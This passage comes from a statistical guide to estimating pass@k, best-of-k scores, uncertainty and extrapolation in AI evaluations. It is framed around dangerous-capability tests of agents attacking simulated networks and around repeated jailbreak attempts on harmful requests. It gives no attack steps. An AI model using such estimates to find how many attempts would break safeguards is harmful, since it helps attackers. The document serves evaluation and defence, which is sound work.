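Sorting the scores makes this quick to calculate. The i-th smallest score is the highest in a selection if the other k − 1 runs all come from the i − 1 runs below it. This can happen in C(i − 1, k − 1) ways, so the i-th smallest score has weight:

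C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k)

Suppose an agent attempts a 32-step simulated attack five times and completes 8, 10, 12, 15 and 31 steps. There are ten ways to choose two of the five runs. The table shows in how many of these pairs each score is the higher one.

| Steps completed | Selections in which it is the higher score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 15 | 3 | 0.3 |
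| 31 | 4 | 0.4 |

The expected best of two is 0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × 12 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.4 × 31 = 20.3 steps. The average of the five runs is 15.2, and the observed best is 31. The expected best is 24.3 for three attempts and 27.8 for four. For five, it equals the observed best because there is only one way to select all five runs.

An observed best therefore means little without the number of runs behind it. An evaluator who ran this agent five times would report 31 steps, while one who ran it twice would probably report fewer, with an average of 20.3 by the best available estimate. That gap would come from the number of runs, not the agent's ability. If the attacker has two attempts, 20.3 is the relevant figure, however many runs the evaluator made.

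The expected best is also closely related to pass@k. An evaluator could estimate pass@2 at every threshold from 1 to 32 steps, counting a run as a success if it completes at least that many. In the example, pass@2 is 1 for thresholds of 1 to 10 steps, 0.9 for 11 and 12, 0.7 for 13 to 15, 0.4 for 16 to 31 and 0 for 32. These 32 values add up to 20.3, the expected best of two runs. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form of this relationship and notes that the two measures are identical when every score is either 0 or 1.

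The separate thresholds can be more useful than their total. The better of two attempts has an estimated 40% chance of getting almost to the end, and otherwise stops at step 15 or earlier. The expected best of 20.3 is about two-thirds of the way through the network, but none of the five runs stopped near step 20. The 40% estimate depends entirely on one unusual run. If that run had stopped at step 16, the expected best of two would have been 14.3.

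Sometimes the attacker's best result is the lowest score, for example when a safeguard evaluation records the percentage of confidential files an agent kept secret. *ProofOptimizer* (2025), a paper on simplifying mathematical proofs, derives the same estimator and adapts it to this case by reversing the sign of every score, calculating the expected best, and reversing the sign of the result. If the five scores above were percentages of files kept secret, the expected lowest of two would be 10.1%.

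### Three meanings of "best"

An agent's reported best result may be its best run on each task, its best complete pass through the benchmark, or the result of its best configuration. These figures can differ greatly. Bjarnason and colleagues' results on 500 software-repair tasks include all three for the model Devstral-2 at the temperature its developers recommend.

| Figure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
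| Minimal scaffold, average of ten passes | 63.5% |
| Minimal scaffold, best of the ten passes | 65.0% |
| Minimal scaffold, best of five runs on each task (pass@5) | 76.2% |
| Fuller scaffold, average of ten passes | 34.9% |

To score the best run on each task, an evaluator takes each task's highest result and averages these results over all tasks. Pass@k and the expected best of k both estimate this average for k attempts. It corresponds to an attacker who can retry each target separately and keep whatever works.

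An evaluator finds the best complete pass by running the whole benchmark several times and reporting the highest total. For Devstral-2, the best of ten passes scored only 1.5 points above the average, because good and bad luck largely cancel out over 500 tasks. Allowing five attempts at each task instead added 12.7 points.

The best pass also has no obvious equivalent for an attacker, because someone who attacks 500 targets once each gets the result of one pass and cannot swap it for a better one. Chance alone could easily have produced the 65.0%. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation here was 1.1 points, so the best of ten passes should be about 1.7 points above the average. If an evaluation has only one task, such as a single simulated network, a pass is the same as a run.

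The best configuration is the most successful combination of model, scaffold and settings. Devstral-2 solved nearly twice as many tasks in the minimal scaffold as in the fuller one, so an evaluator who tried only the fuller scaffold would have badly underestimated the model. An attacker can choose the scaffold and may also improve it, as Wei and colleagues did by having their agent redesign its own working procedure. It is therefore reasonable to report the best configuration in a test of dangerous capabilities.

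The winning configuration's score is likely to be too high. If an evaluator runs twelve equally good configurations once each, and the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the winner's score will on average be about 2.4 points above its true level. Measuring the winner again on new tasks avoids this error. Wei and colleagues split their 90 usable school-level security tasks this way, using 54 to develop the agent and 36 to test it.

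The best configuration can depend on k. For one of the smaller Codex models, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Higher temperatures make the programs more varied, which helps when only one of them has to work. An evaluator who reports pass@100 using the settings that gave the best pass@1 may underestimate what a persistent attacker could achieve.

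A single published figure can combine two of these meanings. For comparison with Codex, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, an openly available model, at three temperatures and reported the best results, which were 6.4% for pass@1 and 21.3% for pass@100. The 21.3% figure reflects both the best of 100 programs on each problem and the best of three temperatures.

### Which agents gain from retries

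An agent's average success rate does not determine its pass@k. The table shows three imaginary agents that each succeed in 10% of single runs.

| Success probability on each task | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on every task | 0.10 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 on half the tasks, 0 on the rest | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 1 on a tenth of the tasks, 0 on the rest | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

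The agent in the top row occasionally solves any given task, so every retry helps. The agent in the bottom row always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never the rest, so retries make no difference. Among agents with the same average success rate, these two have the highest and lowest possible pass@k.

Real tasks vary widely in difficulty, even within one benchmark. Chen and colleagues give three examples from their set of programming problems, on which the largest Codex model had success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The average is 0.36. If all three problems had this probability, pass@10 would be 0.99, but calculating it separately for each problem gives approximately 1.00, 0.84 and 0.05, which average 0.63.

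An evaluator must therefore calculate pass@k for each task before averaging over tasks. Putting the benchmark's overall success rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives too high a figure whenever tasks differ in difficulty, and this error is often much larger than the underestimate that comes from using c/n for each task. For the same reason, a reader who has only a published pass@1 can calculate only an upper limit for pass@k.

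Retries help most on tasks where the agent's chance of success is neither negligible nor already high. Making five attempts instead of one adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success on a task with p = 0.9, and 18 points on a task with p = 0.05. The gain is largest, at about 54 points, when p is about 0.33. With more attempts, the largest gain occurs on harder tasks. For 100 attempts, it occurs at about p = 0.05, where ten runs would more often than not produce no successes. Agents therefore gain most from a large number of attempts when there are many tasks that they can solve but rarely do.

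In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 with the fuller scaffold solved 35.4% of tasks in a single run at temperature 0, almost the same as DeepSWE-preview's 34.4% at its recommended temperature. With five attempts, Devstral-2 reached 60.3%, but DeepSWE-preview reached only 52.9%. If every task had been equally difficult for each agent, both would have reached about 88%. Both agents therefore had many tasks that they nearly always or almost never solved, but Devstral-2 had more tasks that it solved only some of the time.

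Retries can also nearly eliminate a difference in single-run results. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared rules for choosing which positions a diffusion language model fills first. Such models can fill in the words of an answer in any order instead of from left to right. On the programming problems that Chen and colleagues had introduced, a single attempt solved 72.5% with one rule and 58.4% with another. Several attempts solved 90.5% and 90.3%, respectively. Each attempt was a single written answer, not an agent run, but pass@k is calculated the same way for both.

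Like Wei and colleagues, Milletarì and Kundu found that training can affect pass@1 and pass@k differently. They compared a Qwen model before and after further training on 507 tasks from five areas of business, such as retail and banking support. The training raised the single-run success rate in all five areas, by 4 to 15 points. At five attempts the overall difference was no longer statistically significant, and at 20 attempts the results were almost identical, though the data do not rule out a small difference. Milletarì and Kundu conclude that the training mainly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve, without greatly extending the range of tasks it could solve. Comparing only single-run results would show a clear improvement, but that improvement would matter little to an attacker with 20 attempts.

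Developers can also train a model directly to do well over several attempts. Walder and Karkhanis derived their estimators so that training could reward a group of answers for its best member instead of rewarding each answer separately. They tested the method on a set of mathematics problems with Gemma 2, a small Google model. After ordinary training, the model solved 22.2% of the problems in one attempt and 42.6% in sixteen. After training that rewarded the best of eight answers, it solved 20.7% in one attempt and 48.4% in sixteen. A ranking by pass@1 would therefore place the second version lower, even though it solves more problems in sixteen attempts.

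## How uncertain a best-of-several figure is

Counting selections gives the right pass@k on average, but an evaluator has only one set of runs, and the estimate from that set may be far off. The standard error measures how much the estimate would vary, as a standard deviation, if the evaluator repeated the whole evaluation many times. For the success rate on one task, c/n, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). On a task that the agent rarely solves, the standard error of pass@k is larger than that of the success rate from the same runs, and the standard error of pass@k grows as k approaches n.

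### Why overlapping selections add little information

With ten runs and k = 5, the estimate of pass@5 averages over 252 selections of five runs. These selections all reuse the same ten runs, so the estimate is less precise than an average of 252 independent results would be. Two selections picked at random share two or three runs 79% of the time and share none only one time in 252.

Milletarì and Kundu use these overlaps to derive the exact variance, which is the square of the standard error, for one task. Take two selections of k runs that have r runs in common. Together they contain 2k − r different runs, so both consist entirely of failures with probability (1 − p)²ᵏ⁻ʳ. If they had no runs in common, that probability would be (1 − p)²ᵏ. The difference between the two is the amount by which the selections rise and fall together. Averaging it over all pairs of selections gives:

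Variance = Σ wᵣ × [(1 − p)²ᵏ⁻ʳ − (1 − p)²ᵏ], for r from 1 to k

The weight wᵣ = C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k) is the share of pairs with exactly r runs in common. When k is 1, the formula reduces to p(1 − p)/n, the variance of the ordinary success rate. When k equals n, there is only one selection, so the ten runs together yield a single yes-or-no observation of whether any run succeeded.

The table shows the result for ten runs of a task with p = 0.07.

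| k | True pass@k | Standard error from ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

A standard error of 0.50 is the largest that any quantity between 0 and 1 can have. When the true pass@10 is 0.52, the evaluator will report either 0 or 1, with almost equal probability. Twenty runs would reduce the standard error to 0.32, and forty to 0.22.

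Fang and colleagues recommend collecting between 2k and 4k runs per task. They base this on the worst case, in which every problem has the success probability that makes the estimate noisiest. With 32 runs and k = 16, the 95% margin of error was at most 5.0 percentage points on a set of 164 programming problems and 2.0 on a set of 974. With 128 runs and k = 32, it was at most 3.4 points on the 164 problems and 7.9 on a set of 30 mathematics problems.

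These margins are for averages over many problems, where much of the noise cancels out. On a single task, the same worst case gives a margin of about 64 points with twice k runs and 43 points with four times k. This rule is therefore unreliable for an evaluation built around one simulated network. Even ten tasks with twice k runs each would have a worst-case margin of about 20 points.

### Zero, three or six successes in ten runs

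The usual 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this method on simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 results each, where they knew the true success rate. Even with 100 results, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends either the Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval. The Clopper-Pearson interval is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is usually wider than necessary.

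The table shows the results of all four methods for success counts from ten runs. AISI's tests on simulated corporate networks have produced counts of both three and six out of ten.

| Successes | Bell curve | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.28 | 0 to 0.31 | 0.002 to 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.02 to 0.58 | 0.11 to 0.60 | 0.07 to 0.65 | 0.11 to 0.61 |
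| 6 | 0.30 to 0.90 | 0.31 to 0.83 | 0.26 to 0.88 | 0.31 to 0.83 |

An interval for p also gives one for pass@k on the same task, because pass@k rises whenever p does. The evaluator substitutes each endpoint into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For three successes in ten, the Wilson interval gives a pass@5 interval from 0.43 to 0.99.

When no run succeeds, the bell-curve interval has zero width. The standard error formula uses p, which the evaluator doesn't know and estimates as c/n, so the standard error comes out as zero when c is zero. Milletarì and Kundu point out that the variance formula for pass@k fails in the same way. Hard tasks often produce no successes. If p is 0.07, all ten runs fail 48% of the time, and the bell-curve interval contains the true value only about half the time.

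A one-sided bound is more informative. It is the largest p at which ten failures in a row would still have at least a 5% chance of occurring. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 0.26. An agent with that p has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another ten attempts (pass@10 = 0.95), so ten failures are compatible with both this agent and one that can never succeed. Getting the bound below 0.05 takes 59 runs without a success, and getting it below 0.01 takes 299.

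The intervals for three and six successes overlap heavily, so the two results may not reflect a real difference. Under Fisher's exact test, if the two agents were equally capable, the nine successes would be equally likely to fall on any nine of the twenty runs, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as three and six would be 0.37. If one agent succeeded three times in ten, the other would have to succeed nine times in ten for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. If the true success probabilities were 0.3 and 0.6, an evaluator would need 40 to 50 runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

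Failing to detect a difference does not show that the agents are equal. An increase in success probability from 0.3 to 0.6 would matter a great deal to a defender, and these data can neither establish it nor rule it out.

### Bayesian alternatives

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which gives how plausible each value of p is before any runs, and updates it with the results. Its 95% credible interval contains p with 95% probability, provided the prior is right. The 95% in a confidence interval refers instead to how often the method would capture p over repeated evaluations.

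With a uniform prior, which treats every p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, the estimate of p after c successes in n runs is (c + 1)/(n + 2). That gives 0.33 for three successes in ten and 0.58 for six. If the two agents have independent uniform priors, the one with six successes has the higher p with probability 0.90. This is consistent with the Fisher result, because the test measures how often agents with equal p would produce a gap at least this large, while the uniform priors make large differences between agents common.

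Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose replacing pass@k with Bayesian estimates of this kind. Their method also handles graded results, such as wrong, partly right and right. They ran language models 80 times on each question in four sets of competition mathematics problems, and counted how many repetitions a ranking of eleven models needed to settle into its final order. On one set, the Bayesian ranking took 44 repetitions on average, compared with about 70 for the best version of pass@k. On another, the figures were 27 and 49. On a third, the ranking often failed to settle within 80 repetitions, whichever method was used.

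The final order in this experiment was the ranking by average success rate, which is always identical to the Bayesian ranking under a uniform prior. The experiment therefore shows that pass@k is a slow way to find out which model has the highest pass@1. It does not test which model is the most dangerous to a target that allows eight attempts, and the two correct rankings can differ. Hariri and colleagues also object that pass@k has no exact formula for its variance. The formula based on overlaps supplies one, though the variance it gives is often large.

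Their simulations show how many runs it can take to tell similar models apart. Two simulated models had average success rates of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions. With 80 repetitions of every question, the method ranked them correctly 84% of the time. Reaching 95% took 199 repetitions, or almost 6,000 runs per model.

A uniform prior can distort the level of risk even when the ranking is right. After ten failures in ten runs, it gives an estimated p of 0.08 and a 48% chance of at least one success in the next ten attempts. From the same data, the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near 0 and 1, gives a 29% chance, and counting selections gives 0. The problem grows with the number of tasks. If an agent has no chance on any of 50 tasks and so fails all ten runs of each, the method of Hariri and colleagues would put its average success rate at 8%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 10%. This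 is because it applies the same optimistic prior to each task separately and treats the errors as if they cancelled out. A hierarchical model avoids this by estimating from the data how success probabilities vary across tasks, so 50 tasks without a success lower the estimate for each one.

Results from an earlier version of a model can also serve as a prior, which is attractive when runs are expensive. In further simulations by Hariri and colleagues, such a prior improved rankings based on few repetitions, but using too many old results made later rankings worse. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a prior based on a weaker predecessor would lower the estimate for a new model whose abilities had jumped.

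### Too few runs and too few tasks

The credible intervals of Hariri and colleagues account for random variation between runs on a fixed set of questions. How an agent would do on other tasks of the same kind is more uncertain, because those tasks might be easier or harder.

Milletarì and Kundu treat the tasks in a benchmark as random draws from a larger population. With M tasks and n runs of each, the variance of the average success rate is:

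Variance = τ²/M + (average of p(1 − p))/(M × n)

Here τ² is the variance of p between tasks. More tasks reduce both terms, but more runs per task reduce only the second.

In a simulated example, 20 tasks had success probabilities drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and each task was run 20 times. The average success rate was 0.48. Treating the 400 runs as 400 independent tasks gave a standard error of 0.025, while the correct calculation gave 0.073. Most of the correct standard error came from having only 20 tasks. Run noise accounted for 0.020, so even unlimited runs of the same tasks would have left a standard error of about 0.07, while the incorrect calculation would have given a figure that shrank towards zero as runs were added.

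The same arithmetic applies to the 500 software-repair tasks that Bjarnason and colleagues used. DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of them in the fuller scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes. If the tasks were a random sample of software-repair problems, a single pass would estimate the agent's success rate on all such problems with a standard error of about 2.1 points. Averaging ten passes would reduce the standard error only to 1.6 points, at ten times the cost.

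Which standard error to report depends on the claim. A claim that an agent can take over one particular network involves no sample of tasks, so the standard error only needs to include run noise. A claim that an agent can take over corporate networks in general must also include the uncertainty from sampling tasks. The same decomposition applies to pass@k, with each task's pass@k in place of its p. Milletarì and Kundu add that the formula assumes independent tasks drawn from the population of interest, and that more runs cannot correct an unrepresentative selection of tasks.

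Comparisons between agents are easier, because both can attempt the same tasks. A hard task then lowers both scores, so averaging the per-task differences removes much of its effect. The difference on any single task is still subject to run noise. When Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training on 104 banking-support tasks, the observed success rate changed on 97 of them, but the 95% interval for the change excluded zero on only 46. About five would do so by chance if the training had had no effect. Their intervals also use the bell-curve method, which makes them too narrow for small counts, so the number of reliable changes is probably below 46.

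### Dividing a fixed budget

For the average success rate over a population of tasks, the formula favours new tasks over repeated runs. If a run costs the same on any task and preparing a new task costs nothing, one run on each of as many tasks as possible gives the smallest standard error. Preparing a realistic task can be expensive, however. Let a be the cost of preparing one and b the cost of a run. The best number of runs per task is then:

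n = √((a/b) × (average of p(1 − p))/τ²)

When success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of p(1 − p) is twice τ². In that case, if preparing a task costs as much as eight runs, the evaluator should run each task four times.

This calculation changes for pass@k, because estimating it without further assumptions takes at least k runs per task. The table shows three ways to divide 400 runs when k = 10. Half the tasks in the population have p = 0.07 and the other half are impossible, so the true average pass@10 is 0.26.

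| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error of the average pass@10 | Standard error on one task with p = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 0.069 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.077 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.095 | 0.22 |

Ten runs per task give the most precise estimate of the average but very little information about any one task. Collecting two to four times k runs per task makes sense when a report draws conclusions about individual targets, or when there are no more tasks to add. It may waste money when the goal is an average over a large population.

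An evaluator can also free up runs for repeats by skipping some tasks in an existing benchmark. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) considers an evaluator who planned five runs of each of 880 coding tasks but cannot afford them all. One run per task would give the exact planned score if the five results on every task would have agreed, but the evaluator cannot tell from one run whether they would have. The paper's method therefore reserves part of the budget for repeats. If the evaluator allows tasks to be skipped, the method decides how many to skip by weighing the information gained from extra repeats against the uncertainty about the missing tasks. It selects the tasks and runs at random before seeing any results, which keeps the interval valid.

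How many tasks an evaluator can safely skip varies greatly between benchmarks. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed agent comparisons with only part of each benchmark's tasks. With the decision threshold set at zero percentage points, 15% of the tasks were enough for AppWorld and 25% for tau-bench, but SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software-repair problems, 27% of comparisons remained unresolved even with 95% of the tasks. With a threshold of ten points, 35% of its tasks were enough. The higher threshold did not reduce the share needed on the other three benchmarks. It stayed at 15% for AppWorld and 90% for SWE-bench Verified, and rose from 25% to 35% for tau-bench.

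When the evaluation consists of one expensive task, the only choice is how many runs to make. Stopping as soon as the agent succeeds saves money but biases the reported success rate upward. On a task with p = 0.07, an evaluator who stops at the first success and reports one divided by the number of runs will report 0.20 on average. Fixing the number of runs in advance avoids this bias. An evaluator who stops early should say so, because a success on the fifth run of five carries different information from one success in five planned runs.

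### Choosing the highest score

Picking the best of many configurations also biases a result upwards, because the highest score is partly due to luck. Bjarnason and colleagues ran ten identical passes of Qwen3-32B in the fuller scaffold at the model's recommended temperature, and the highest score was 2.5 points above the average.

The bias grows slowly with the number of configurations. If they are all equally good and their scores follow a bell curve, the highest of two scores is on average 0.6 standard deviations above the true value, and the highest of a hundred is 2.5 above. The size of the standard deviation matters more than the number of configurations. On one task with a success probability of 0.3 and ten runs per configuration, the best of twelve identical configurations will have 5.4 successes on average instead of 3. The probability that at least one reaches six is 44%, so a search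 over scaffolds can easily raise the reported result from three successes in ten to six without improving the agent.

Real differences between configurations reduce the bias. Suppose the true scores of twelve configurations have a standard deviation of 3 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The winner will then lead the average by about 5.5 points, of which about 1.1 are luck. If all twelve were equally good, the lead would be about 2.4 points, all of it luck.

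Rerunning the chosen configuration and discarding the runs used to choose it gives an unbiased estimate of its success rate, because the new runs had no part in the selection. Pooling old and new runs would bring some of the bias back. New runs on the same tasks remove the luck of the original runs, but the configuration may still suit those tasks unusually well, especially if someone adjusted it to them. Only new tasks remove that advantage. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) covers automated searches in which a language model proposes a series of scaffolds. It divides the tasks into three sets: one for the search and the final choice, one for auditing the process, and one used only to score the selected scaffolds.

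A fresh score from ten new runs has an interval as wide as the ones for three and six successes. The chosen configuration may also not be the best, because a better one may have scored lower by chance during the search. In a test of dangerous capabilities, the fresh score may therefore underestimate what an attacker could achieve with a better configuration. Rerunning several of the leading configurations and reporting all the new results reduces the chance of missing a better one, without the bias of reporting only the highest score.

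## Predicting success over more attempts than were run

An evaluator who can run each task only ten times may need to know what an attacker could achieve in 1,000 attempts. Counting selections of k runs from the n completed runs works only when k is at most n, so estimating success over 1,000 attempts requires an assumption about runs the evaluator didn't make.

That assumption matters more for some tasks than for others. If one run in ten succeeded, the lower end of the Clopper-Pearson interval for p is 0.0025, and even at that value, 1,000 independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability 0.92. If no run succeeded, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 attempts could be anywhere from 0 to nearly 1. If ten runs solved 70 of a benchmark's 100 tasks, the uncertainty is therefore mainly about how many of the other 30 would be solved with more attempts.

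### Extending the curve

The simplest method extends the pass@k curve beyond the last measured point. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured such curves on mathematics and programming problems, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On a set of competition programming problems, Google's small Gemma-2B model rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. They found that most of the curves roughly followed the formula:

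pass@k ≈ exp(a × kᵇ)

Both a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. As k grows, kᵇ shrinks towards zero and pass@k approaches 1. Taking logarithms twice turns the curve into a straight line, so an evaluator can calculate pass@k directly for every k up to n, fit a line through those points and extend it to k = 1,000. This assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data. Wei and colleagues cite the formula to explain why extra attempts bring diminishing returns.

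Brown and colleagues fitted the formula to curves they had already measured, so even a good fit doesn't show that it can predict success over more attempts. Some fits were poor, particularly for a set of formal mathematical proofs. With only a few runs, there may also be no successes to fit the formula to. Ten attempts by Gemma-2B at each of the 140 programming problems would produce an average of 0.28 successes in total. An evaluator would usually see none, and would have no sign that 10,000 attempts at each problem would solve about ten of them.

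Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, identify further problems with fitting a line. Ordinary regression assumes that the points have independent errors of equal size. But the estimates of pass@1, pass@2 and so on have errors of different sizes, and these errors are correlated because the estimates all come from the same runs. The curve may also follow a power law only at large k, in which case a line fitted to the first ten attempts has the wrong slope. In their tests, some of the extended lines predicted success rates above 100%.

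### A tail of very hard tasks

A power law is surprising for independent attempts. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially, faster than any power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests that the models were supposed to refuse. The failure rate fell exponentially on each problem and each request, but for most models the average across problems or requests followed a power law.

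They attribute the difference to the number of very hard tasks. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark have p = 0.1, a quarter have p = 0.01, an eighth have p = 0.001, and so on. The table shows the average share still unsolved.

| Attempts per task | Share of tasks unsolved |
|---|---|
| 10 | 65% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 8% |

With each tenfold increase in attempts, the agent solves nearly all the tasks at one level of difficulty and almost none of the harder ones. The share of tasks left unsolved therefore halves each time, so it follows a power law in the number of attempts, even though the chance of failing any single task does not.

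Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version. If the density of success probabilities p is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ near zero, for some positive b, the average failure rate is proportional to k⁻ᵇ at large k. Under mild conditions, a power law in the average failure rate also implies a density of this shape near zero. A smaller b means that more tasks are very hard and the average failure rate falls more slowly as k grows. This b corresponds to −b in the formula of Brown and colleagues.

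The theory also explains an exception. The failure rate for harmful requests to Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, fell faster than any power law. Attackers had succeeded with every request within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no tail of very hard requests to slow the fall in the average failure rate.

This explanation suggests another way to forecast, which is to estimate how success probabilities are distributed across tasks and then calculate pass@k from that distribution for any k. In simulations where Schaeffer and colleagues knew the true exponent, this method's relative error was about a tenth of line fitting's. The forecast still depends on the shape the evaluator chooses for the distribution, especially near zero, where a few runs yield almost no successes. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the power laws may appear partly because benchmark designers aim for a spread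 of difficulty and researchers prefer to report striking patterns. Neither reason would make a power law likely on a new set of attack targets.

### Fitting the spread of difficulty

Kazdan and colleagues use a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its density is proportional to pᵅ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵝ⁻¹. Depending on the parameters, most tasks may be hard, most may be easy, or they may gather at both ends. If each task's p comes from this distribution, the probability of c successes in n runs is:

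C(n, c) × B(c + α, n − c + β) / B(α, β)

B is the beta function, which statistical software can calculate. This is the Beta-Binomial model. The evaluator finds the α and β that make the observed counts most likely, and then forecasts:

pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

At large k, the forecast failure rate falls in proportion to k⁻ᵅ, which is a special case of the tail that Schaeffer and colleagues describe. The model uses the success counts directly, so it does not set p = 0 for a task with no successes in ten runs.

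The method also gives more runs to hard tasks. It always assigns the next run to the task with the fewest successes so far, and breaks ties by choosing the task with the fewest runs. With 100 tasks, half with p = 0.3 and half impossible, and a budget of 1,000 runs, an equal split gives every task ten runs. Under this rule, each task with p = 0.3 is run only until its first success, which takes 3.3 runs on average, so each impossible task gets about 17. Extra runs on easy tasks would add little, because an attacker with 1,000 attempts is almost certain to solve a task whether p is 0.25 or 0.75. The unequal run counts do not invalidate the fit, because the choice of the next task depends only on results already in the data.

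Kazdan and colleagues tested forecasts for up to 1,000 attempts against records of 10,000 attempts per problem, covering programming, mathematics and harmful requests. In the main comparison, each method used 10,000 attempts in total, or between 50 and 100 per problem. Their method came closest to the true curve across models and datasets, and in some cases its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. The older distribution-fitting method of Schaeffer and colleagues consistently underestimated pass@k at large k. Only the new method used extra runs on hard tasks, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from those runs. In simulations, the extra runs helped most when a few very hard tasks were mixed with many easy ones.

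In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) allow a mixture of up to four Beta distributions, for benchmarks whose tasks fall into distinct groups. They tested this on 104 model-benchmark pairs in mathematics and science, with 80 recorded answers per question. Their forecasts of the average of pass@1 to pass@60, made from ten answers per question, had a mean error of 2.9 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for substituting c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Where there were already k answers per question, counting selections was more accurate than the mixture. With 30 questions and five answers each, the method's confidence intervals were 25 to 30 percentage points wide, and all of them contained the value calculated from 80 answers. However, forecasting 60 attempts from 10 answers is a much smaller extrapolation than forecasting 1,000 attempts from 10 runs.

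A Beta distribution gives every task some chance of success, so the forecast approaches 100% as attempts increase, even if some tasks are impossible. *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark of real paid jobs for agents, avoids this by multiplying pass@k by a ceiling below 1, which represents limits such as running time and budget. But this also lowers the values the evaluator has already measured. With a ceiling of 0.8, an agent that succeeded in half its single runs would receive a pass@1 of 0.4, even though the limits had already affected those runs. Adding a separate group of impossible tasks to the fitted distribution would avoid counting the limits twice.

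### What the runs cannot determine

Two distributions of task difficulty can produce the same results in the runs an evaluator makes but very different results over more attempts. For example, an evaluator might run each task twice. In one population, 20% of tasks are impossible and the agent has a 0.625 chance of success on each attempt at the rest. In another, the agent always solves 20% of tasks and has a 0.375 chance on each attempt at the rest. Both populations give no successes on 31.25% of tasks, one success on 37.5% and two on 31.25%. With ten attempts per task, the share of tasks with no success is 20% in the first population and 0.7% in the second. Adding more tasks would not help the evaluator distinguish the two populations if each task were still run only twice.

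Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that this problem is general. Their model treats tasks as random draws from a population and pools the success counts. If p is a task's chance of success on one run, then with n runs per task, the share of tasks with each number of successes depends only on the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ. Pass@k depends on the averages up to pᵏ. The counts therefore determine pass@k for every k up to n, but for larger k they generally leave a range of possible values. Adding tasks makes the known averages more precise but doesn't remove this range, because only more runs per task provide the averages of higher powers.

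In special cases, the range narrows to a single value. For example, if two runs per task show that the average of p² equals the square of the average of p, all tasks must have the same p, which determines pass@k for every k.

The theorem does not apply in the same way to a fixed list of tasks, where each task has its own p and the full distribution of its results would determine that p. But an evaluator with ten runs sees only one count per task, which gives little information about a p as small as 0.001, so treating the list as fixed does not make the forecast precise.

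If a share u of tasks remains unsolved after n runs, the failure rate at k attempts, for k of at least n, lies between u^(k/n) and u. For example, if 30% of tasks are unsolved in ten runs, the failure rate at 100 attempts is between 0.3¹⁰, or 0.0006%, and 30%. The upper limit applies if 30% of tasks are impossible and the agent always solves the others. The lower limit applies if the agent has the same chance of solving every task on each attempt, about p = 0.11, so that 30% of tasks fail ten times in a row by chance.

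This range would remain even if the 30% were exact. If the 30% comes from 30 unsolved tasks out of 100, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for u is 21% to 40%, so the failure rate at 100 attempts could be from practically zero to 40%.

Using all the counts can give a narrower range. Singh and Singh calculated this range for four sets of results from the 10,000-attempt records of Brown and colleagues, as if the evaluator had made only 16 or 64 runs per problem. GSM8K contains school-level mathematics problems, MATH contains harder ones, and CodeContests contains competition programming problems.

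| Problems and model | Failure rate at 1,000 attempts | Range from 16 runs | Range from 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
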